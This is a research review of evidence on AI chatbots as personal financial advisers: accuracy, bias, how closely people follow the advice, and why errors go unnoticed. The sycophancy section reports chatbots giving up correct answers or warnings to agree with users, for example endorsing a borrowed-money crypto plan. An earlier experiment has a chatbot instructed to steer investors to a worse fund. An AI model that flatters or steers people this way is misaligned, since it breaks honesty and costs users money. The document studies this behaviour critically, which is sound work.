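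Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Randall reports that the company serves more than 750 advice firms, which benefit if people decide that chatbots are unsafe without an adviser. Chen adds that Saturn has been pressing the British regulator to regulate AI financial advice. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Saturn had no commercial reason to choose a more lenient pass rule. Chen describes the findings as independently corroborated by more than a dozen news outlets, but those outlets reported Saturn's numbers rather than repeating the test.

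### Advice over a lifetime

Saturn's test is about rules and details. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) instead asked what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's general advice all their lives. They compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. Under this theory, people should save in good years, keep a reserve for bad ones and spend their savings in retirement, so that their spending varies less than their income. Young people can usually take the risk of holding more shares, because most of their wealth is in future wages, which tend to be less risky than the stock market.

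The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and then ask it for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated many lives, with random pay rises, job losses and market returns. At each age, the program gave each simulated person a prompt written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the numbers in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 wrote the advice, a second model turned it into amounts to save and invest, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly.

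By age 30, nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings, while many of the real respondents, at all ages, had saved little. Nearly all of the simulated people also invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and the share of their money in stocks fell after age 45. These patterns match standard recommendations and would be an improvement for most of the real respondents. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

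GPT-5.2's advice was weaker when circumstances changed. If someone who has $30,000 in savings and normally spends $3,000 a month loses their job for three months, life-cycle theory suggests drawing on the savings and cutting spending only a little. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend sharp cuts even when people had enough savings. It also recommended spending too little in retirement, relied on round numbers and simple rules, and let portfolios drift with the market instead of restoring the intended mix. A more structured prompt that gave full details and mentioned life-cycle planning made the recommended spending steadier but didn't fix the portfolio drift. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such a prompt.

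The advice also depended on who wrote the prompt. Simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with prompts by men than with prompts by women. The gap was similar between people with high and low financial literacy, and between those who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance. To find the cause of the gender gap, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". About a third of the gap in recommended stock funds came from the label alone, and the rest from differences in what men and women wrote. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

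However, higher wealth at 60 doesn't prove the advice was better. Part of the gap comes from holding more shares, which is riskier, and GPT-5.2 already recommended more saving than the theory usually implies. The study also leaves out housing, insurance and managing debt, which are common subjects in the British tests. It measures the general direction of the advice, so it wouldn't detect a wrong ISA limit.

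### Whether the advice fits the person

Advisers have a duty to check that a recommendation suits both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on income, savings, debts and how soon they need the money. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which of these facts affect a model's recommendations. They invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the clients' traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the predictions.

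They use the term "heuristic collapse" for a decision that should depend on many facts but depends mostly on one or two. If *s* is each trait's share of the predictive weight, then:

**feature concentration = sum of s² over all traits**

The client's stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight in GPT-4o's recommendations on stocks. This gave the recommendations a concentration score of 0.78, on a scale where 0.10 means ten traits matter equally and 1 means one trait has all the weight.

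| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in stock recommendations | With a required web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |

A 30-year-old with a steady job and a 63-year-old with debts might both describe themselves as aggressive investors. A model that bases its recommendations mostly on that word will suggest similar portfolios to both, although a market crash would hurt the older client much more. Each portfolio may look reasonable on its own, so the problem shows up only when someone compares portfolios across many clients.

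With web search, the models spread money over more kinds of investment, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. The paper's text reports that GPT-4o's concentration in stocks rose by 16% with search, but the published portfolio weights imply that it fell by 12% to 16%.

The evidence for collapse is weaker than the term suggests, especially for newer models. GPT-5.4 gave nearly half of the weight to traits other than risk tolerance. Recommendations on tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the client had an education goal, but a good adviser would do the same, since one of the products was a college savings plan. Ross and Lo also varied most traits independently, so age and savings, for example, were almost unrelated. These traits are more closely related in real clients, and an adviser can infer a lot about the others from one of them.

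Age had little influence on most of these models, but GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks to older people in the life-cycle study. The prompts may explain the difference. Ross and Lo gave each client one of four risk-tolerance labels, from conservative to aggressive, so a model could base its recommendation on the label alone. People who write in their own words may not mention their risk tolerance, so a model has to use their age and circumstances instead.

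### Differences between chatbots

Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini studied whether chatbots agree with each other by giving seven of them three invented cases (University of Georgia, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). In one, a 30-year-old parent with an income of $100,000, no mortgage, an unemployed spouse and two children asked how much to keep for emergencies. The chatbots' recommendations ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 (Quartz, 2026).

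This range may only reflect chatbots choosing different points within normal advice. If the family spends about $6,300 a month, the lowest figure covers about three months of expenses and the highest about six, which are the two ends of a common rule of thumb. On retirement, all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of savings a year, the traditional figure, and the researchers judged the advice sound overall.

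Differences by race and gender are harder to justify, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. Meta AI recommended fewer stocks for women. Chatterjee suggests that a model may assume a minority worker would take longer to find a new job. A larger reserve could be reasonable if that were true for the person asking, but the model would be applying a group average with little information about that person.

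The finding on race conflicts with the life-cycle study, where labels for race had no effect. The two studies looked at different outcomes and chatbots, so both results may be right. But Choukhmane and colleagues used hundreds of real prompts, while the Georgia study used three cases. With so few cases, a quirk of one scenario can look like a general bias, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation between answers.

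### Three standards for one answer

Saturn reports that chatbots fail most of the time, while Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* summarises the life-cycle study favourably. Both can be right because they apply different standards. Advice can follow the rules, be a sensible plan for people in general, or suit the person who asked, and an answer that meets one of these standards can fail the others.

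In this example, a 63-year-old in the UK has £25,000 and must pay for a new roof next year. The table shows assessments of three invented answers, assuming that the £20,000 ISA limit applies.

| Advice | Follows the rules | Sensible in general | Suits this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put £25,000 in a share fund in an ISA | No, £5,000 over the limit | Yes | No |
| Put £20,000 in a share fund in an ISA and £5,000 in a savings account | Yes | Yes | No, shares may fall before the bill comes |
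| Put £20,000 in a cash ISA and £5,000 in a savings account | Yes | Too cautious for most long-term savers | Yes |

Saturn's test mostly covers rules and completeness. Choukhmane and colleagues test whether the plan is sensible, and Ross and Lo test whether it responds to the person. Which? combines several standards into one mark, so its scores don't show which standard a chatbot fails. Accuracy probably also varies by country. The British tests depend on UK rules, and the chatbots tended to give American information when the testers didn't name a country, so they may do better on American questions.

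Whether an answer follows the rules is the easiest thing to grade, because an expert can look up the relevant limits and deadlines. Suitability is the hardest, since competent advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a client and the chatbot may not have the facts it needs. A low score on rules is also easier to fix than a low score on suitability. A chatbot could get most limits and deadlines right by searching official sources, but those sources don't include the user's circumstances, such as needing a new roof.

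### Human advisers and no advice at all

Neither Saturn's 57% nor the marks from Which? come with a score for human advisers on the same questions. Advisers can look things up and ask the client for missing facts, so they would probably do better than the chatbots on hard tax questions, but many of their answers might also lack one of Saturn's required items. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79% on the final Chartered Financial Analyst exam, above an estimated pass mark of 63%, according to The Daily Upside. Only 49% of human candidates passed in February 2025. A lack of financial knowledge is therefore probably not chatbots' main weakness, although exam questions include the client facts that real users leave out.

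Choukhmane and colleagues cite studies which found that advice from human professionals is often expensive and can be poor, that conflicts of interest influence it, and that some advisers commit misconduct. Human advisers also treat men and women differently, partly because clients ask for different things, as in the life-cycle study. Another study they cite, by Rumpf and colleagues, compared recommendations from ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. The models responded far more strongly to a client's risk preferences, which fits with Ross and Lo's results, but their answers also varied a lot at random. In human advisers' favor, *Got Money Questions?* (Jain, 2026) cites research in which clients of certified financial planners received more comprehensive planning, though this measures how much the planners covered and doesn't show whether they were right.

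For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no professional advice. Only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. People without advice also make expensive mistakes. Studies cited by Choukhmane and colleagues found that many employees don't claim their employer's full pension contribution, and that many homeowners don't switch to a cheaper mortgage when they could. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of pay, somebody who earns $50,000 and saves nothing gives up $1,500 a year.

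A chatbot that got this employee to start saving could do a lot of good even if some details were wrong. But a mistake about a rule can leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. A saver who never asked about the pension and left it alone would probably not have faced the £17,500 charge.

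## Do people follow AI financial advice, and does it cost them

Wrong pension advice can cause a tax charge only if someone follows it. Choukhmane and colleagues assumed that their simulated savers followed every recommendation exactly, but real people often follow advice only in part, and some ignore it. Researchers can measure how much people follow advice by asking them to make a financial choice, showing them advice, and letting them choose again.

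### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first choice to the advice that the person then moves:

**weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)**

Suppose a saver first puts 40% of a pension in shares, a chatbot recommends 80%, and the saver settles on 70%. The weight given to the advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the saver ignored the advice and 1 if the saver followed it completely.

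The weight of 0.75 shows only that the advice had a lot of influence. The move to 70% may be an improvement for a 30-year-old saver with a steady job, but it is probably over-reliance for one who retires next year and will need the money. The weight is the same in both cases, so identifying over-reliance also requires judging whether the advice was wrong for that person.

The formula also fails when the first choice already matches the advice, as often happens with yes-or-no decisions, because there is no distance to move. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, therefore count how often the final decision agrees with the advice, but people can agree with advice without being influenced by it. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes a trial that the regulator ran with the Behavioural Insights Team. In the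 first round, participants stayed 14.5% closer to deliberately unsound suggestions than to sound ones. The unsound suggestions put 20% of the money in cash, but people who received no advice also kept about 20% in cash, so much of the agreement was a coincidence.

For a portfolio with several products, researchers compare the whole pattern of changes with the changes the adviser recommended. Suppose the saver starts with 40% in shares and 60% in bonds, the chatbot recommends 80% and 20%, and the saver ends with 60% in shares, 30% in bonds and 10% in cash. The recommended changes were +40, −40 and 0, and the actual changes were +20, −30 and +10. The weight is:

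**(20 × 40 + 30 × 40 + 10 × 0) / (40² + 40² + 0²) = 2,000 / 3,200 = 0.625**

The saver went about 63% of the way, and also put some money in cash, which the chatbot hadn't suggested.

### Most people go part of the way

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions in which the employee bears the investment risk. The employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw one of two portfolios made by an AI model, and could then revise their choice. A computer simulation of each portfolio up to age 60 determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (at most about $20), so both return and risk affected the payment.

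The two recommended portfolios came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which had received the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money in products rated high or very high risk, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. Participants knew the advice came from AI, but not which model wrote it.

After seeing the advice, 81% of the participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the one they had seen. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who made changes and 0.41 among all participants. Some people might have changed their portfolios on a second look anyway, so Choi and colleagues also compared people who saw GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio with people who saw GPT-4o's. The GPT-4 Turbo group ended up with about 14 percentage points more in high-risk products, compared with a 40-point gap between the recommendations. Across the whole portfolio, about 37% of the difference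 between the recommendations appeared in people's final choices, with a margin of error of six to seven points. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no reliable difference.

Compared with the cautious advice, the aggressive advice raised the expected return by 1.2 percentage points a year and volatility by 2.1 points. It did not detectably change the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Whether the advice cost people anything depends on how much they could afford to lose. Choi and colleagues assigned the portfolios at random, so some people who could not afford large losses probably saw the aggressive one, but the study doesn't show which participants ended up with too much risk. It also had no group that chose twice without advice, so it can't show whether either recommendation was better than none.

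A saver's risk can therefore depend on which model they ask, and can change if they ask the same model again. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, it gave its most common portfolio only 16 times.

Some participants probably followed the advice too little. About 27% believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But participants reported this belief after making their decision, so some may have been justifying their choice.

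The evidence of a benefit is better for robo-advisers, specialised services that build and often manage a client's portfolio. A 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that robo-advice improved both diversification and risk-adjusted performance, especially for investors who had been poorly diversified. Chatbot users have to make the trades themselves and can stop halfway, which clients can't do when a robo-adviser trades for them.

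### Sound and unsound advice in Canada

The Ontario trial included plainly bad advice, whereas neither portfolio in the pension experiment was clearly wrong. Across two rounds, 7,771 Canadian adults took part, and most received a suggestion for dividing a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, bonds and similar investments, and cash. Participants were asked to treat the money as their own, but their choices had no financial consequences for them.

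A short questionnaire on age, attitude to risk and time horizon sorted people into growth, balanced and conservative investors. A suggestion was sound if it fitted the person's type and unsound if it clearly didn't. In the second round, for example, the unsound suggestion for conservative investors was to put 75% in shares. That round also had a group with no advice, so a weight of advice can be estimated for each type. The table shows the average percentage in shares, and the weights are calculated from these rounded averages.

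| Investor type | No advice | Sound suggestion | Chosen after it | Weight | Unsound suggestion | Chosen after it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 0.26 | 15% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 0.32 | 20% | 35% | 0.29 |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 0.47 | 75% | 45% | 0.25 |

People moved between a sixth and just over a quarter of the way towards the unsound advice. They gave more weight to the sound advice, but this doesn't prove they recognised its quality. Most of the unsound suggestions were further from their own opinions, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people discounted distant advice more heavily.

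The same problem affects one of the trial's main results, which is that people who received sound suggestions deviated from them 74% less than people who received unsound ones. Without advice, growth investors put 57% in shares, which is 23 points from the sound suggestion and 42 points from the unsound one. Growth investors who ignored the advice would therefore still appear to follow the sound suggestion more closely.

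The unsound advice could have been costly with real money. It led conservative investors to put about $2,000 more of their $20,000 in shares than similar people who got no advice. If shares fell by 30% and the other assets held their value, the extra shares would add $600 to the loss.

Participants also ignored some good advice, and under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance when they decided how much cash to hold. Every suggestion in the table included only 5% in cash, which earned no interest in the trial. People who received sound advice still kept 14% to 23% in cash, only two or three percentage points less than people who received no advice.

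### A fund that always pays less

Mistakes are hard to count when the right portfolio depends on the person, so Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice between two funds in which one always paid less. Of the 3,700 people in their final sample, 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or as a bank. The investors' earnings depended on the outcome.

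Each investor first chose how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For somebody who invests 100 units each time, the share of the market's growth that is left after fees is proportional to:

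**Provider A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18**

**Provider B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18**

Provider B therefore pays about 2% more whatever the market does. For someone who invests 45 units, Provider A is better, because its figure is 39.13 and Provider B's is 37.83. The ranking changes at about 67 units. Investors without advice chose the better provider 63.7% of the time.

The other investors could chat with an adviser, either a person or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, before choosing. The researchers decided at random which provider the adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbot to promote that provider and paid human advisers a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose it. The table shows how often investors chose the better provider.

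| Adviser | Promotes the better provider | Promotes the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person who reported working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Other participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider, 65.6% of investors chose it. In the formula for expected loss per question, this would be the chance that a user acts on a wrong answer. But 36.3% of investors chose the worse provider without any advice, so the chatbot caused only about 29 percentage points of the 65.6%. The formula includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, so we have to subtract them to measure the harm that a chatbot adds.

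The mistakes also cost participants very little. An investor who put in 100 units each time and chose the wrong provider lost about 6 pence on average. The same percentage loss, roughly 2%, on a £50,000 pension pot would be about £1,100. Participants may have checked the advice less carefully than they would with their savings at stake. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can lead people into a worse choice, but weak evidence about how often this would happen with large sums.

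Investors who talked to the bank's chatbot knew that their choice would affect the bonus of another participant, who played the bank, but this didn't make them noticeably more sceptical. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. The result supports this only for a vague warning, since investors didn't know which provider would earn the bank its bonus. A notice such as "the bank earns more if you choose Provider A" might have had more effect.

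### How often the advice has to be right

We can use these results to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be to improve people's choices. Let *n* be the share who choose well without advice, *g* the share who do so after good advice, and *b* the share who do so after bad advice. If the advice is right with probability *q*, the share who choose well is *q* × *g* + (1 − *q*) × *b*. The chatbot improves choices on average when:

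**q > (n − b) / (g − b)**

With the neutral chatbot, the threshold is (63.7 − 34.4) / (87.2 − 34.4), or about 55%. This is low, because guessing between two providers is right half the time. It isn't comparable to a chatbot's accuracy on open questions about tax or pensions, where a guess is almost always wrong.

The threshold varies a lot between investors. Those who put in at least 67 units, for whom Provider B was better, chose well 87.7% of the time without advice. This rose to 95.0% when the neutral chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to 48.4% when it promoted the worse one, so their threshold is about 84%. Investors who put in less chose well only 28.1% of the time without advice, 74.4% with good advice and 15.8% with bad advice, so their threshold is about 21%. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would harm the investors who put in at least 67 units and help the others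 a lot.

The first group scored somewhat higher on financial literacy, but Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people may simply choose the fund with the lower management fee. That habit gives the right answer only for larger investments. Whether they rely on knowledge or on this habit, people with a good way of deciding have more to lose from a persuasive chatbot.

The calculation also assumes that a chatbot is as persuasive when it recommends the worse provider by mistake as when it is instructed to promote it. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to find the better provider in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time. The bad advice in this experiment therefore came from the instructions rather than a lack of ability, so an accuracy benchmark run without those instructions would not have revealed the risk.

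### Bankers, chatbots and both together

Yang and colleagues ran their experiment with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks, with a final sample of 130 people. In October and November 2021, customers visiting two branches decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, with €100 to invest in each. The loans were real, and their outcomes were already known. The researchers chose a small share of the customers by lottery and paid each of them the result of one decision.

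The AI was a program trained on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would fail to repay, not a chatbot. One group received the program's advice directly, and another received the advice of a banker who had seen its risk ratings and had the final say. Both sources were right on seven of the ten loans.

On the four loans where the banker with AI and the AI alone gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time when it came from the banker with AI and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Over all ten loans, the difference was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for other factors. A third group received the same advice as the banker's group but didn't know that AI was involved. These customers followed the advice about as often, so attributing it to a banker seems to have mattered more than the combination of banker and AI.

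Following the advice more closely raised payoffs here because the advice was right more often than wrong. Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 45% higher in the group with the banker. The gain in euros was probably much smaller, because they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives total losses a very large weight. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding default on eight more loans out of every 100 would produce the reported difference but raise the average payoff by only about €8 per loan. The researchers also warn that the result could reverse with unreliable AI, since a banker's involvement would make customers trust bad advice more.

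The Ontario trial compared similar sources but found no statistically significant differences in how closely participants followed the suggestions. Each participant received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. Participants followed the suggestion most closely when it came from Alex using the tool, deviating from it 8.9% less than with Alex alone. If the source had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur 3.7% of the time, which is above the 1.25% limit the trial set to account for multiple comparisons. With Kai, they deviated 3.5% less than with Alex alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The source also made no clear difference to how people responded to unsound advice.

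In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the bank's chatbot was more persuasive than people. It moved choices 10 points more than other participants acting as advisers did when promoting the better provider, and 14 points more when promoting the worse one. The gap was smaller when the chatbot was compared with professional financial advisers, and could be due to chance when they promoted the worse provider. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

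These results may conflict less than they seem to. In Germany and Canada, people received a fixed recommendation, and the groups differed mainly in who it came from. In the experiment with the two providers, each adviser also had to argue for a choice, and GPT-5 mini may have argued better than most people. A banker's name can make a fixed recommendation more convincing even if a chatbot would be more persuasive in a live conversation. Attitudes may also have changed, because the German experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released.

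### Liking an adviser without following it

People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to the quality of its advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, asked 64 participants to play an investor with particular needs, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. A language model asked about these needs and then discussed several companies with the participant, who rated each one as an investment. A financial expert had scored how well each company fitted the investor's needs, so the researchers could check whether the conversations led people to suitable shares.

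Some participants compared an AI adviser that used the investor's profile with one that didn't. Others compared two personalised AI advisers, one outgoing and the other careful and reserved. The model often identified an investor's needs as well as a human adviser, but it did less well when those needs conflicted. When it got them wrong, its advice had little effect or steered people towards unsuitable shares. Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They trusted the outgoing adviser more and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse.

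The study is small, and each comparison uses only about half of the participants. The role-play may also have made bad advice harder to notice, because someone acting as a cautious investor doesn't worry about a risky share the way a real one would.

The best evidence that a favourable opinion doesn't always lead to action comes from a study of charitable giving rather than investing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

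Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendation. Yet there was no statistically significant difference in average donations between participants who talked to the AI (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40).

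Part of the explanation for this result is that the AI and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. Similar recommendations should lead to similar decisions even if people follow one source much more closely. The AI also affirmed the person's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so it usually gave people little reason to change their minds.

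The experiment also can't rule out a sizeable effect. The margin of error on the difference between the AI group and the group without advice is nearly £6, so the results are compatible with the AI having no effect or reducing donations by about a third.

People know how generous they want to be when they donate, and no expert can show that £30 is the wrong amount. When they invest, they are often unsure which fund is cheaper or how much of a pension to keep in shares, so they have more reason to defer to an adviser. The lack of an effect on donations therefore doesn't suggest that people would ignore a chatbot's advice on funds, and the experiment with two providers shows that many don't. The finding that high ratings don't guarantee influence does apply to investments, so a bank has to record what customers do with a chatbot's advice.

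### Surveys of use and reported losses

Lloyds Bank estimates that 28 million UK adults, about half the total, use AI to help manage their money. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, a 2025 Lloyds survey found that roughly one in three retail finance customers do so every week. Lloyds serves customers through an app, so it benefits if people see AI as a normal part of banking. "Managing money" can cover anything from a shopping budget to a pension transfer, so the number of people who take serious financial risks on a chatbot's advice must be much smaller.

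Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Opinium, a market research company, of 836 UK retail investors. It found that 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% would use it when deciding where to invest.

The Ontario trial also surveyed its participants, and about 10% of them had used AI for financial information or advice. Over 90% of these users reported relying on the output at least moderately in their financial decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team misreads its own data when it states that 29% of Canadians use AI this way. The 29% refers only to the third or so of participants who had used an AI application in the past year.

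That is far more reliance than in the experiments, where people typically moved halfway toward the advice or less. One reason may be that a survey answer such as "to a moderate extent" can mean following only part of the advice. People who choose to ask a chatbot are also probably more willing to follow it than people who are assigned its advice in an experiment. The experiments may therefore understate how closely regular users follow AI advice.

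Evidence on losses is weaker. In a survey by Pearl.com, 19% of respondents reported losing more than $100 because of AI financial advice. Pearl.com sells answers from human experts, so it benefits if people distrust answers that no human has checked. Even if every respondent answered honestly, the figure wouldn't show that AI advice does more harm than good.

The survey counts losses but not gains. Suppose 19 people in a group of 100 each lose $300 after following a chatbot's advice, and 40 others each gain $300. The group would be $6,300 better off overall, but the survey would count only the 19 losses. It also relies on people to notice their losses and judge whether bad advice caused them. Someone who follows a chatbot's sound advice to buy an index fund just before the market falls may report a loss from bad advice. Someone who pays an unnecessary fee for 20 years because of a chatbot's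 mistake may never notice it and report nothing.

The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. The 19% would be a good result if 25% of similar people who didn't use AI lost more than $100 on financial decisions in the same period, but alarming if only 5% did. Even with a comparison group, AI users may differ from other people in ways that affect their losses, such as trading more often.

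A bank could get a much better answer by offering an AI adviser to a random half of its customers and comparing both halves a year later, including customers who were offered the adviser but never used it. The bank would have to record fees, tax charges, missed pension contributions and the risk people took, because changes in their balances would depend heavily on the market that year.

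## Why wrong answers go unnoticed, and what reduces over-reliance

In the experiment with two funds, most investors chose the worse one when a chatbot promoted it, although a short calculation using the fees would have shown that the advice was bad. People miss wrong answers for several reasons, and most of the evidence for these reasons comes from outside finance.

### The effort of checking

One of the largest experiments used a task close to an analyst's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw each table with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, but only the last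 seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven had a wrong statement.

Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct value. The extra step made people reject fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. That is true, but the report doesn't mention that overall accuracy did not fall. The extra step would still be a bad idea for a firm that loses far more from missing an error than from rejecting a correct figure.

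The researchers also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but it made no clear difference. Because the bonus was so small, this result is weak evidence about how carefully people would check a decision about their pension.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong, the mistake would cost £200, and a check would catch it four times in five. The check is then worth:

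**0.05 × 0.8 × £200 = £8**

Someone who would need an hour to find the official rule might reasonably not check a chatbot's answer. But if a mistake could lead to a £17,500 tax charge, the check is worth £700. Users rarely know how often the chatbot is wrong or what a mistake would cost, so they struggle to judge whether checking is worthwhile.

People also don't seem to direct their checking at the answers that need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them incorrectly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did, a difference that their existing trust in chatbots explained better than anything about the answers.

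### Answers that sound competent

Chatbots write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the quality of the writing doesn't help users spot errors. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested how much style affects people's judgement of financial advice. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off credit card debt or building emergency savings, with three versions of the advice for each. All three gave the same recommendation, figures and main reasons, but one sounded like a neutral AI assistant, one like a certified financial planner, and one like a member of an online forum sharing a personal story. Some of the 285 American participants saw the correct source label, some saw a false one, and some saw none.

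Participants rated the expert style about a third of a standard deviation clearer and more relevant than the AI style, and about a quarter of a standard deviation less likely to be harmful or misleading. When they ranked all three versions of a new piece of advice, 47% put the expert style first, 29% the forum style and 24% the AI style. The result was almost the same among people who saw no labels. Compared with no label, an expert label raised people's willingness to follow the advice by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while an AI label made no significant difference. Yet only 7% said the source had influenced their ranking.

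Anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a financial planner, so an expert tone is poor evidence of expertise. But the researchers had checked that the advice was accurate, so the study doesn't show whether the expert style would have hidden a mistake. It also measured only what people said they would do for somebody in a story. Participants were more cautious about decisions with large or lasting consequences, for which their concern about harm was more than 0.4 standard deviations greater.

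Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm chatbot and the rest a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often. The questions weren't about personal finance, but the result fits the earlier finding that people trusted an outgoing AI investment adviser more even though its advice was worse.

### After a run of correct answers

Users may become less watchful when a tool is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate chatbot could therefore make fewer mistakes while its users accept a larger share of them, as in the invented example of the bank's upgrade.

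Beck and colleagues looked for a similar effect but found none. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the other seven. Three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust, and participants who missed the early errors wouldn't have known the AI had started badly. However, Bengio and colleagues report, citing other research, that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.

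None of these studies tested financial advice. A user may ask a financial question every few weeks and not learn for years whether the answer was right, so a long run of apparently correct answers may include some that were wrong.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A user who doubts an answer might question the chatbot, but this helps only if the chatbot doesn't simply agree with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users even when that makes answers less accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The chatbot at first expresses concern. The user replies that they have tested their strategies and only want help finding a good interest rate. This doesn't make the plan any safer, but the chatbot drops its warning and suggests lenders.

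In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on questions from FinanceBench and the Finance Agent Benchmark. In one test, the user told the model its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. In a second, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In the third, the prompt contained invented user beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on FinanceBench for four of the eight models.

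| Model | Question alone | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | User's preferences conflict with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
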